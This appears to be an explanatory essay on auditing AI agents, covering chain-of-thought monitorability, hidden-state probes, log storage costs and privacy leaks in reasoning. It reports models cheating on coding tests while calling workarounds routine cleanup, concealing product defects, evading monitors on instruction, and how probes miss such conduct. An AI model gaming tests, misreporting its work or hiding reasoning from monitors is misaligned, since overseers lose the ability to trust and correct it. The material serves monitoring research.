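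Most of the fall came from shorter reasoning. At the same effort setting, Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of equal length, much of the gap closed, but some remained. In one test, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, while its reasoning appeared to justify the answer independently. That is close to the pattern an auditor suspects in the billing run. In another test, which used impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to acknowledge openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as routine code cleanup. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

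In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says its findings are "largely based on adversarial evaluations", meaning tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. This qualifies the finding that Astra can sometimes avoid detection, since a model that can do so on instruction may never do it otherwise. One of the standard evaluations, ShadeArena, also gives the model a covert side task. But Astra's monitorability also fell on the health and coding tests, which did not ask it to hide anything. An operator who never gives such instructions should therefore still expect to learn less from Astra's text than from Sol's.

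OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor found serious misconduct in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Some of that difference could arise because the monitor misses more of Astra's misconduct. This would explain the whole difference only if the monitor were less than half as likely to catch misconduct by Astra as by Sol, which seems unlikely because OpenAI says that highly destructive actions are usually visible without the reasoning.

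OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal the reasoning it needs for a task inside text about something else. This gives the argument from necessity some support. If a task requires written reasoning, that reasoning still seems to be readable, but fewer tasks require it.

### Control over the reasoning text

A chain of thought is weaker evidence if the model can shape it at will. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at this. The researchers gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a problem with an instruction about the reasoning text, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The models followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued to break it.

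Larger models had somewhat more control. Longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it, and reinforcement learning cut one small model's score by more than a factor of ten. Models scored slightly higher when told that someone was monitoring them. These trends suggested that the problem might stay small, since developers were increasing both reasoning length and the amount of reinforcement learning.

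A month later, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) found that a little extra training could increase models' control over their reasoning. Training four models on 240 examples of following instructions about their reasoning raised their average score on unfamiliar instructions from 2.9% to 8.8%. The new score is still low, but a developer could produce the same effect by accident while training a model to follow instructions in general.

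Astra's control was much greater. OpenAI found that it followed the instruction in 60.9% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, it solved a physics problem while alternating capital and small letters throughout. Its control also rose during reinforcement learning, the reverse of the earlier trend. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish what Astra wrote in its reasoning, and is still investigating the cause.

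*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute report published on 2 December, found a similar change across developers. It concludes that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still found it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and the report gives no figures for how often they leave content out in ordinary use.

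Long agent runs should therefore be more trustworthy than short ones in this respect. The billing run has only a few sentences of reasoning, so it benefits little.

### Solving problems without written working

The institute also measured what models can do without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网, Astra solved competition mathematics problems estimated to take a strong student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was problems estimated to take about 6 minutes.

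An outside test gives a similar but less certain answer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task can be, measured by the time people take, before the model's success rate falls to half when it writes no reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, so they were too easy to show its limit. A curve fitted to the short-answer benchmarks alone gave two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail them all, and got 19 minutes. Their final estimate is probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour.

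The exact figure depends on those assumptions, but the improvement over earlier models is clear from the raw scores. On competition mathematics without written working, Astra got 77% right and GPT-5.5 got 39%. On lookups that require following several links in a row, they scored 100% and 63%. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put GPT-5.5's time horizon at about three minutes and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, going from 3 minutes to 24 would take three years, but Astra came out within months.

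A model that solves a problem that takes a student forty minutes has not necessarily done forty minutes' worth of hidden planning. The student may spend most of the time trying approaches that fail, while the model may recognise the type of problem at once or try several approaches in parallel. Adding 500 counting numbers to the prompt raised Astra's score on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens contained no information about the problem and added almost nothing to the network's serial depth, but they let it do more computation in parallel. A limit on serial depth therefore does not fully limit what a model can work out without showing it in the text.

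In the billing run, a developer would need perhaps five minutes to decide whether to correct the function or change the test, so a model with Astra's ability could plausibly decide before writing any text.

### Architecture or greater capability

OpenAI attributes the loss of monitorability to greater capability. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons: agents now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and better pretraining has made them much smarter without any written reasoning. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture does not explain the change in models' control over their reasoning, which rose along with their ability to work without writing.

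Redwood Research is not persuaded and says the cause is unclear. It says the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Astra's large gains on tasks with many dependent steps fit this explanation, but better pretraining could also have produced them.

Pachocki's statement about depth leaves plenty of room for an effect. If every current OpenAI model is within a factor of two of GPT-4, one could have half of GPT-4's depth and another twice its depth, so Astra could be up to four times as deep as Sol. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* cites a rough finding that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of task a model can do without writing. The rise from 6 minutes to 40 is 2.7 doublings, which would need

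1.3^2.7 ≈ 2.0

times as many layers. On these figures, added depth alone could account for the whole increase. But the 1.3 is uncertain, because deeper models also tend to differ in other ways, and repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones. The calculation shows only that a factor of two is not small enough to rule architecture out.

The two explanations also overlap, since a deeper network is more capable in a single pass. OpenAI could separate them by testing whether Astra is more monitorable with fewer loops, or by comparing the monitorability of two similar models trained with and without looping. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessor, but without details of Argon's design this is only weak evidence for the capability explanation.

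If greater depth is the main reason models write less of what an auditor needs, developers could publish the depth of their models and agree on a limit. If the main reason is general capability, every stronger model will tend to write less of it, whatever its architecture.

### Whether hidden states can fill the gap

Computation that a model does not write down still takes place in its hidden states. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read those states, and Pachocki hopes to use such monitors alongside text monitoring.

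Short unwritten steps leave readable traces. In the earlier examples, Anthropic's lens showed "spider" when the model had to work out which animal spins webs, and an activation verbaliser's descriptions suggested that Claude had calculated 491 before it called the rigged tool. Each case involved only one or two steps, and the researchers already knew the results. A 40-minute problem might involve dozens of intermediate results spread over many layers and tokens, but a verbaliser describes one hidden state at a time.

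Competition mathematics would be a good test of verbalisers because researchers can calculate the intermediate results independently. They could have a model answer without writing out its working, and count how often the verbaliser's descriptions contain the right intermediate values. However, a verbaliser is itself a language model, so it might pick up the question from the hidden state and solve it. To check for this, the researchers could replace one intermediate value in the hidden states with another, as Anthropic did with the spider and the ant. If the descriptions changed to the new value, they would reflect the model's computation rather than the verbaliser's.

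The UK AI Security Institute's *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) judged methods for auditing unwritten reasoning too immature for broad safety-critical use. Less than four months later, Astra's ability to reason without writing out the steps jumped, so the need for these methods has grown faster than the evidence that they work.

A model with recurrent depth runs the same layer several times for each token, producing one hidden state per loop. A probe trained on hidden states from the first loop may misread those from the third. If the number of loops varies, the log must also include the number used for each token, because a replay with a different number would produce different hidden states.

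Probes can fail after ordinary retraining too. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers, and a probe raised an alarm whenever the first was above 2. The values below are invented.

| Model | About to take a shortcut | Not taking a shortcut | Probe's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 and 0 |
| After retraining | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | 1 and 1 |

The retrained model still represents the shortcut, and a new probe that read the second number would detect it perfectly, but the old probe never flags it. This can happen because training adjusts all the layers together, so a concept can move to another direction as long as later layers learn to read that direction.

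Such an error is easy to miss because the probe still produces plausible scores. If the average score for shortcuts fell after an update, the operator might conclude that the agent had improved. The operator should therefore retest each probe on labelled runs from every new version of the model, and should not compare scores between versions until the probe has passed. The operator should also keep the old probes, because records from older versions still have to be scored with them.

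### Training a model to write more informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, argue that developers can reverse some of the loss. Their method rewards a model when its reasoning text helps to predict its output. For a prompt x, the model generates several chains of thought z and outputs o, and the reward for each pair is

r = (1 / length of o) × [log p(o given x and z) − log(average of p(o given x and z′))],

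where the average covers all the chains z′ generated for the same prompt.

Suppose the billing agent generates four chains of thought. Two describe the test as out of date, and after either of those the agent edits the test with probability 0.9. The other two attribute the failure to the function, and after either of those the probability is 0.1. The average is 0.5, so if the agent edits the test after a chain of the first kind, the reward is log(0.9/0.5) ≈ 0.59 before division by length. If all four chains contained only "fix the failing test", the probability would be 0.5 after each, and the reward would be log 1 = 0.

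The training also concentrates the reward on the least informative three-quarters of the chains, so the model cannot do well just by improving text that was already clear. The model is also penalized if it starts to produce different outputs after the same reasoning, which discourages it from inventing a private code.

The researchers tested the method on models that earlier training had made hard to monitor. One was a small coding model that had learned to cheat on tests and hide it. Another was a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to conceal product defects when acting as a customer-support agent.

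| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: runs that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Coding: cheating runs that the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Coding: other runs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Support: runs that denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Support: deceptive runs that the monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Simply rewarding longer reasoning in the coding model raised the share of cheating runs caught to only 3.9%, so the improvement did not come from length. A third experiment used a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to reason briefly. On graduate-level science questions, the method restored 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the token savings.

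These are large improvements, but the recovery was incomplete. The monitor still missed most of the coding model's remaining cheating, and the support agent still denied defects more often than before it was trained to conceal them, when it did so in less than 1% of runs.

The method also helped probes that read a model's hidden states partway through its reasoning to predict whether the response would be safe. Their predictions improved on three sets of harmful requests. On one set, accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, rose from 71.4% to 80.2%.

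The main weakness for an auditor is that a rationalisation can earn the reward. The remark about renewal dates predicts the edit very well, even if it wasn't the reason for the edit. Anwar and colleagues tested whether the reasoning actually influenced the outcome by cutting the reasoning short and measuring how much the outcome changed. Influence increased in the coding and support models but not on the harmful requests. When a cue in the prompt favoured one answer to an ethical question, the share of chains containing a passage that affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

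The method also goes against the common warning, made by Korbak and colleagues, that rewarding or punishing the content of reasoning can make it less faithful. Anwar and colleagues reply that their reward never uses a monitor's verdict, so the model does not learn which monitor to avoid. They do not know whether the gains persist after further training or under deliberate attempts at evasion. They have not yet extended the method to agents that work over many steps, where generating and scoring alternative continuations takes much more computation.

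## The cost of storing, recomputing and reading the records

Hidden states may contain what an agent leaves out of its text, but they take up far more space than the text. The estimates in this section assume a model with the dimensions of Llama 70B (80 layers and 8,192 numbers per hidden state) and 2 bytes per number. They also assume 1,300 runs of 5 million tokens each, or 6.5 billion tokens in total. The number of runs matches that of the Hugging Face investigation, but the figures are illustrative and don't come from any company.

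The monthly costs are based on the single-region rates in Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing*, about 2 cents per gibibyte (1.07 billion bytes) for standard storage and 0.12 cents for archive storage.

| What the operator stores | Per token | All 1,300 runs | Standard, per month | Archive, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, as token IDs | 4 bytes | 26 GB | $0.48 | $0.03 |
| 64 projections | 128 bytes | 832 GB | $15.50 | $0.93 |
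| Hidden states, one layer | 16 KB | 106 TB | $1,980 | $119 |
| Hidden states, all layers | 1.3 MB | 8.5 PB | $159,000 | $9,500 |

Archive storage suits records that people rarely open. Google Cloud charges for at least a year of storage, plus 5 cents per gibibyte to read the data. Retrieving one run with all its layers would cost about $305, and retrieving all 1,300 runs would cost about $397,000, the same as three and a half years of archive storage.

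A large company could afford even the cost in the last row for 1,300 runs, but it could hardly afford to log all its agents' work this way. Agents processing a trillion tokens a day would produce 4 TB of token IDs and 1.3 million TB of hidden states in that time. Keeping one day's hidden states in standard storage would cost about $24 million a month.

### Recomputing hidden states from the tokens

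An operator can avoid most of this expense by storing only the tokens and recomputing the hidden states when an auditor asks for them. All the tokens are known by then, so software can process them together instead of one at a time, computing each layer for every position before moving to the next. If the harness deleted or summarised text during the run, the software needs a separate pass for each version of the input, because a token's hidden state depends on everything before it.

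A pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. For a model with 70 billion parameters, all 1,300 runs would need

2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 9.1 × 10²⁰ operations.

A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take about 630 hours. At an assumed $3 an hour, that costs $1,900.

This rule of thumb leaves out self-attention's comparisons with earlier tokens, which matter in long runs. In the assumed model, they add about 4 × 80 × 8,192 ≈ 2.6 million operations for each earlier token. With 100,000 earlier tokens in the input, attention would need nearly twice as much arithmetic as the parameters do, and the total cost would rise to about $5,400. Recomputing a single run would still cost an auditor about $4, compared with $122 a month to keep that run's full hidden states in standard storage.

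Serving software already supports this approach. Schmitt-Ulms's *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* describes a feature for saving hidden states in vLLM, a widely used program for running models. The first version saved states only for the prompt, but a user could get the states for a finished run by submitting the whole run as a prompt and asking for one more token. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, the current version can also save the states of tokens as the model generates them.

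Recomputation works only if the auditor has the exact tokens, the same weights and permission to use them, and if the new calculation closely matches the old one. At 2 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB, which costs only about $2.60 a month to store.

Access to the model is harder to guarantee. Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had locked it away, and any later replay would need OpenAI's permission. A company has the most reason to lock a model away after a serious incident, when auditors also most need to replay its runs.

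Running a model over stored tokens is much safer than letting the agent run again, because the model takes no actions and needs no tools or internet access. An operator could therefore agree in advance to run an auditor's probes over stored tokens on an isolated machine, even for a model that no one is otherwise allowed to use. Resampling would need broader permission, because the model would write new text and might request new actions.

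### Why a replay may not match exactly

Even with the same tokens and weights, recomputed hidden states usually differ slightly from the originals. Computers round the result of each addition, so changing the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000 because rounding removes each 4 in turn, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010.

The order of addition can change because servers process many users' requests together in batches, so other users' traffic can change the last digits of an agent's hidden states. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a chip adds four numbers for each request. With one request in the batch, the chip splits the sum between two processors, which gives (a + b) + (c + d). With four requests, the chip has enough work to give each processor whole requests, so each processor adds a + b +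 c + d from left to right.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* brought wide attention to this explanation in September 2025. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also names varying batch sizes as the largest source of the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and version of the chips can also change a model's responses, so a record should include both.

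Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested almost exactly what an auditor would do. They had a model generate a response, then processed the prompt and response in parallel in a separate copy of the software. At each position they compared the two runs' scores for every possible next token, and counted a match only if every bit agreed. They tested the modes that some programs offer for repeatable results, using two implementations of attention, FlashAttention 3 and Triton.

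| Software and mode | Matches on Llama 3.1 8B, out of 384 | Matches on Gemma 3 4B, out of 384 |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 53 | 5 |
| vLLM, repeatable, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| vLLM, repeatable, Triton | 384 | 192 |
| SGLang, default | 59 | 5 |
| SGLang, repeatable, FlashAttention 3 | 384 | 5 |
| SGLang, repeatable, Triton | 3 | 3 |
| Vosti | 384 | 384 |

A repeatable mode that works perfectly for one model may therefore fail for another. Vosti, the researchers' own system, fixes the order of the arithmetic however the server schedules its work. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

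Exact repeatability slows a server down. Zhao and colleagues measured one generation step for a batch of 32 requests. It took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software and 88.4 with software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size. Their own system took 32.6 milliseconds. It pads every batch to the same size during generation, which keeps the order of addition the same. Their guarantee covers repeating a request on the same hardware and software, but not a parallel pass over the finished response.

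Other measurements show that making output repeatable slows generation substantially. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of SGLang's repeatable mode at about 34%. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's repeatable modes, but more slowly than SGLang's. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a whole batch's speed fell by 56% when one request that needed repeatable output was added to ten that did not. The paper proposes enforcing repeatability only for the requests that need it. An operator could do this just for agents that can change billing code.

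Most audits of hidden states do not need the recomputed states to match the originals exactly. If an auditor reruns an agent from its original prompt, a tiny rounding difference can change one token and, with it, all the later reasoning. When the auditor instead recomputes states from stored tokens, the tokens cannot change, so a rounding difference might only move a probe's score from 0.910 to 0.909. Some models may be more sensitive, especially those that send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, because rounding could change which parts receive the token.

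In one encouraging check, reported in *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), two different programs produced hidden states that agreed to within 0.1% at every token. The test used tiny models and 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the 16-bit numbers assumed here. An operator can check its own system by storing a few projections during each run and later comparing them with recomputed values.

### Measuring hidden states during a run

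Recording projections or full states live avoids relying on a later replay, but it can slow the agent down, mostly by interrupting the model and moving data off the chip. A server that processed 5,000 tokens a second would have to move 6.6 GB of full hidden states every second. The arithmetic is negligible, since computing 64 projections from one layer takes about a million operations per token, compared with the 140 billion the assumed model needs to process the token.

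DMI-Lib, the system Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, reduced this overhead by copying the states into a reserved area of the chip's memory and moving them to the main computer while the model kept working. It added 0.4–6.8% to the time for processing a fixed set of requests and about 6% when requests arrived continuously. Older research tools added 34–71% in comparable tests with a fixed set of requests. Writing the data to disk instead of discarding it lengthened one test from 384 to 403 seconds.

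These figures hold only while the connection between the chip and the main computer can keep up with the data. When Yu and colleagues recorded data from 325 points in a model while it was rapidly processing prompts, the overhead rose above 570%. In one test, dropping the data for some requests cut the overhead from 692% to 56%. Their software can prioritise requests that match a rule, so an operator could keep complete data for its riskiest agents and drop data from the others first.

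vLLM's built-in feature is slower, according to ProjectDMX's *DMI vs. vLLM Hidden State Extraction*. It cut the speed of prompt processing by 20–42%, compared with 2–14% for DMI-Lib, although the developers of DMI-Lib ran this comparison themselves. Recording less is much cheaper. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) captured one layer of a 7-billion-parameter agent and found no measurable delay for a single request and a delay of 0.067% for a batch of eight. That figure does not include running the probe.

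Recording can change what the model computes. Yu and colleagues found that most measuring points left the output identical to the last bit, but capturing attention's queries and keys changed it slightly at 16-bit precision because the software could no longer combine certain steps. The log should therefore record which measurements were active.

Khatri's software, Undercurrent, can run probes inline or asynchronously from a background queue. An inline probe finishes before the model continues, so it can stop the agent. On a laptop processor running GPT-2, a small and very old model, eight small inline probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or 2.7% of the time the model took to generate it. Khatri gives no figures for GPUs, where each token takes less time and the same delay would be a larger share.

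When a background probe is slower than the model, the operator must choose between slowing generation and losing measurements. Khatri tested a probe that took about twice as long per token as the model. When the software dropped data that the probe could not keep up with, generation kept its speed, but the probe processed only about half of the 1,008 hidden states. When the software waited for the probe, the probe processed all of them, but generation slowed by 53%. An operator that chooses speed should log every gap, or an auditor could mistake missing measurements for low scores.

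Having a second model read the text usually takes far more computation. A monitor as large as the agent needs about as much arithmetic to read each token as the agent needed to process it. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes outperformed language-model monitors at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a probe attached to the serving model was over twice as fast as a setup with a separate safety model, the smallest of the three tested, and needed 1 GB less memory.

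Using a probe to choose what a second model reads saves less compute than using a probe alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that this combination typically matched a stronger language-model monitor while using a third to half as much compute.

### The cost of reading

Text records cost far more to read than to store. Storing the assumed 26 GB costs 48 cents a month, while Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in API credits to analyse a similar number of runs. A person reading 250 words a minute, at three words for every four tokens, would need 250 hours to read one run of 5 million tokens and about 160 working years to read all 1,300 runs.

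AI readers are much faster, but auditors usually ask more than one question, and each new question may need another reading. OpenAI first allowed Wijk and colleagues to process 40 million tokens a minute, so one reading of 6.5 billion tokens would take 2 hours and 43 minutes. OpenAI later raised the limit to 400 million tokens a minute. By then the harder problem was checking the AI readers' work, because their reports were long and hard to understand, and often did not highlight the most important findings.

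Tags reduce the amount of reading, but someone has to review them. The detector in the earlier estimate produced 11.7 tags per run, and only 15% of them were right. Over 1,300 runs, it would produce about 15,200 tags. If a person spent 20 minutes on each, the review would take 5,070 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. These are rough assumptions, and better evidence is scarce. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, for example, did not measure the cost of human review.

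Testing a tag by replay also takes computation. The replay proposed for the billing run needs 300 continuations. If each were 2,000 tokens long, the model would generate 600,000 tokens. Testing twelve tags would take 7.2 million tokens, more than the whole original run. An auditor therefore has to choose which tags to test, and improving the detector may save more money than any reduction in storage.

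### Four designs for the record

An auditor who can still replay the model needs only the exact tokens to answer almost any question about its hidden states. The table shows which questions the auditor can't answer under each design once replay is impossible. It assumes that the operator samples 1% of runs at random in the third design and, in the fourth, saves the hidden states for the latest 10,000 tokens after each of the 15,200 tags.

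| Design | Stored for 1,300 runs | A question it can no longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 26 GB | Had the agent settled on editing the test before it wrote about renewal dates? |
| Text and 64 projections | 858 GB | Did the agent think the job was an exercise, if no projection measured that? |
| Text, and full states for a random sample | 85 TB | What did the hidden states contain in this billing run, if it was not in the sample? |
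| Text, and full states saved only after an alert | 200 TB | What did the hidden states contain in a run that raised no alert? |

Storing only the text is the best choice for an operator that can guarantee access to the weights. Adding projections costs little and preserves the answers to questions that auditors already expect, such as how likely the agent was to edit the test, but it helps little with questions that arise later.

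A random sample is poorly suited to investigating a particular incident. The billing run would have only a 1% chance of being included. If 5 of the 1,300 runs contained a rare kind of misconduct, the sample would include at least one of them only about 5% of the time. But a sample lets an operator train new probes after a model is no longer available and check what kinds of behaviour the existing probes miss. The sample should consist of whole runs, because an auditor cannot find a settled point from scattered tokens.

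Saving states after an alert keeps the data most likely to matter, provided the detector works. A temporary store of 10,000 tokens per agent would cover a little over three minutes of generation at 50 tokens a second. For 1,000 simultaneous agents, it would hold 13 TB and take in about 66 GB every second. If an agent had settled on an action an hour before the alert, the relevant states would already be gone. The states from the billing run would also be gone if it had raised no alert, since the company discovered the error three months later.

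Most operators do best to keep the exact tokens for every run, a modest set of projections, and the model's weights and software for as long as they keep the tokens. An operator that plans to retire or lock away a model should first use it to recompute the full hidden states of any runs under investigation. These take up 6.6 TB per run, so storing them is affordable only for a small number of runs.

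## Privacy, trade secrets and the law on keeping records

Keeping the exact tokens of every run takes little storage, but the tokens include any personal information the agent read and any secrets its tools returned. Model providers often withhold the raw reasoning, so many operators cannot log it. EU law requires logs from some AI systems and also limits how long companies may keep personal data.

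Suppose a customer of the subscription company asks for a refund after the deadline and explains that she was in hospital. The company's agent looks up her account, and the search also returns a neighbour's. In its reasoning, the agent guesses that she is having cancer treatment, notes that the neighbour got a refund last month with a similar story, and suspects fraud. It replies only that the deadline has passed. If she asks to see the record, the reasoning text is the best clue to why she was refused, but it also contains a guess about her health, an accusation of fraud and her neighbour's data.

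### What reasoning text reveals about people

In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) measured how often models write personal data into their reasoning. They invented 20 user profiles with 26 details each, such as age and health conditions, and 8 situations, such as booking a restaurant. Each of the 4,160 prompts asked the model whether to share one detail in one situation. The researchers also told the model to use placeholders for personal details in its reasoning.

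The eight reasoning models mostly did not follow that instruction. Depending on the model, 19% to 78% of the reasoning texts contained at least one real detail, and no model used a placeholder in more than about 5% of its texts. In a sample of 100 such leaks, about three-quarters were simple recall. For example, a model would write down a user's age before deciding whether to reveal it.

When the researchers forced three models to reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of reasoning texts with private data rose by about 12 percentage points, while the answers became about 10 points more discreet. A company that checks only its agent's replies could therefore think privacy had improved when its logs actually held more private data. The experiment used only models with public weights, and mostly single questions rather than agent runs.

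In a November 2026 follow-up, *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, Otroshi Shahreza found the same pattern with other people's data. The study gave models three invented records and a rule against disclosing anyone's data except the logged-in user's. In 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model, protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Reasoning cut the leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55% to 42%, but 65% of its replies leaked data in the reasoning, the answer or both. An extra instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning made no significant difference to any model. One small model reproduced records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data.

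Agents can also draw conclusions that none of their sources states. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* tests whether they piece together something sensitive from scattered tool results, as the refund agent did with the word "hospital". *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) reports 1,000 cases on each of four models:

| Where the sensitive conclusion appeared | Cases out of 4,000 |
|---|---|
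| Reasoning and answer | 2,855 |
| Reasoning only | 440 |
| Answer only | 402 |
| Neither | 303 |

The reasoning leaked in 82% of cases and the answers in 81%, but a log of both would contain a leak in 92%. All these tests were designed to provoke leaks, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower.

Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*. They found that prompts could substantially reduce personal data in the reasoning of the strongest models, that weaker models needed extra training, and that neither method made the models much less useful. But for an auditor, both methods have the same drawback as Duzan and Cooper Stickland's instruction to concentrate on practical factors. A refund agent might stop writing about illness but still treat ill customers differently.

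### Whether hidden states are anonymous

If a company deletes the text but keeps the hidden states, someone could still recover the text from them, even if each state is a list of 8,192 numbers. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at the last token, so the state determines the prompt.

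The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and measures the distance between their final states as a function of the model's weights θ:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The parts of a transformer are so smooth that D must be either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a thin curve on a sheet of paper. Some weights separate the two prompts, so D is not zero for all weights. Developers start training from random weights, which have zero probability of landing in that set, and the proof shows that ordinary training does not move them into it.

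This reasoning assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the researchers also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models. They found no pair with the same state.

They then built a procedure called SIPIT, which recovers the text. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer:

1. Run the model on possible first tokens until one reproduces the first stored state.
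2. Keep that token and try possible second tokens after it until one reproduces the second state.
3. Continue in this way to the end.

The procedure calculates which tokens are likely to bring the state closer to the stored one, so it does not have to try the whole vocabulary each time. On versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with heavily rounded weights, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary on average and recovered all 50 test prompts exactly. It also recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2, in an average of 28 seconds each.

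Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts from GPT-2 with a different method. Their method is slower, but its mistakes can be detected without the original text, because a wrong token leaves a measurable mismatch. In their comparison, SIPIT took 0.65 seconds per token. At that speed, recovering a run of 5 million tokens would take about 38 days, and recovery from a large model would take much longer. But someone who wanted one customer's message would need to recover only the text up to and including that message.

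Text is much harder to recover from a single hidden state than from one state per token. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, trained networks to turn GPT-2's hidden states back into text. With one state for every token, the network recovered 94% of 32-token passages exactly. With only the last state, another network recovered no passages exactly and got about 8% of the tokens right. The last state may determine the whole prompt in theory, but there may be no known efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

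Text is easier to recover from embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that a model produces to represent a whole text, usually so that software can search for similar texts. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions exactly, apart from capitals and spacing, from the embeddings of one commercial OpenAI model. A company that deletes its transcripts but keeps their embeddings may therefore still hold much of the text in recoverable form.

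Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that stored hidden states should be subject to the same data-protection duties as the prompts. They point out that Hamburg's data-protection authority has argued that a model's weights are not personal data, but that this argument does not cover the states a model computes from a user's text. Their conclusion is convincing for an operator that holds the weights, but less clear for someone who has only the states, because the test under EU law is whether anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. However, an operator that stores hidden states for auditors will usually keep the weights for them too.

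### What a projection gives away

The text may be recoverable from a hidden state's projection, even though nobody can rebuild the hidden state itself. Suppose the run so far reads "the customer is", and three words could come next.

| Next word | Hidden state | First number | First two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | (2, 1, 5) | 2 | (2, 1) |
| ill | (2, 4, 1) | 2 | (2, 4) |
| new | (5, 1, 3) | 5 | (5, 1) |

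If the log contains only the number 2, the word could be "late" or "ill". If it contains (2, 4), the word must be "ill", even though the third number is missing.

The record recommended earlier keeps 64 projections per token. At 16 bits each, they take up 1,024 bits, while fewer than 18 bits are enough to pick one token from the vocabulary. Someone with the weights and the projection matrix W could therefore try tokens in the same way as SIPIT and compare the projected values. Bell measured how far projections bring prompts together. For k projections of a state with d numbers, the distance between similar prompts fell roughly to a fraction

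√(k/d)

of its original size. For 64 projections of 8,192 numbers, that is about 0.09. The prompts are closer together and easier to confuse, especially after rounding, but they remain distinct. Nikolaou and colleagues tested only full states, so it is uncertain how well the attack would work here. Until an operator has tried it, it should protect per-token projections as carefully as the text.

A single probe score for a whole run contains far too little information to reconstruct the text, but it can still reveal the attribute it measures. For example, the score from a probe for "the user is ill" would still indicate whether the refund customer was likely to be ill, even if the company deleted the whole conversation.

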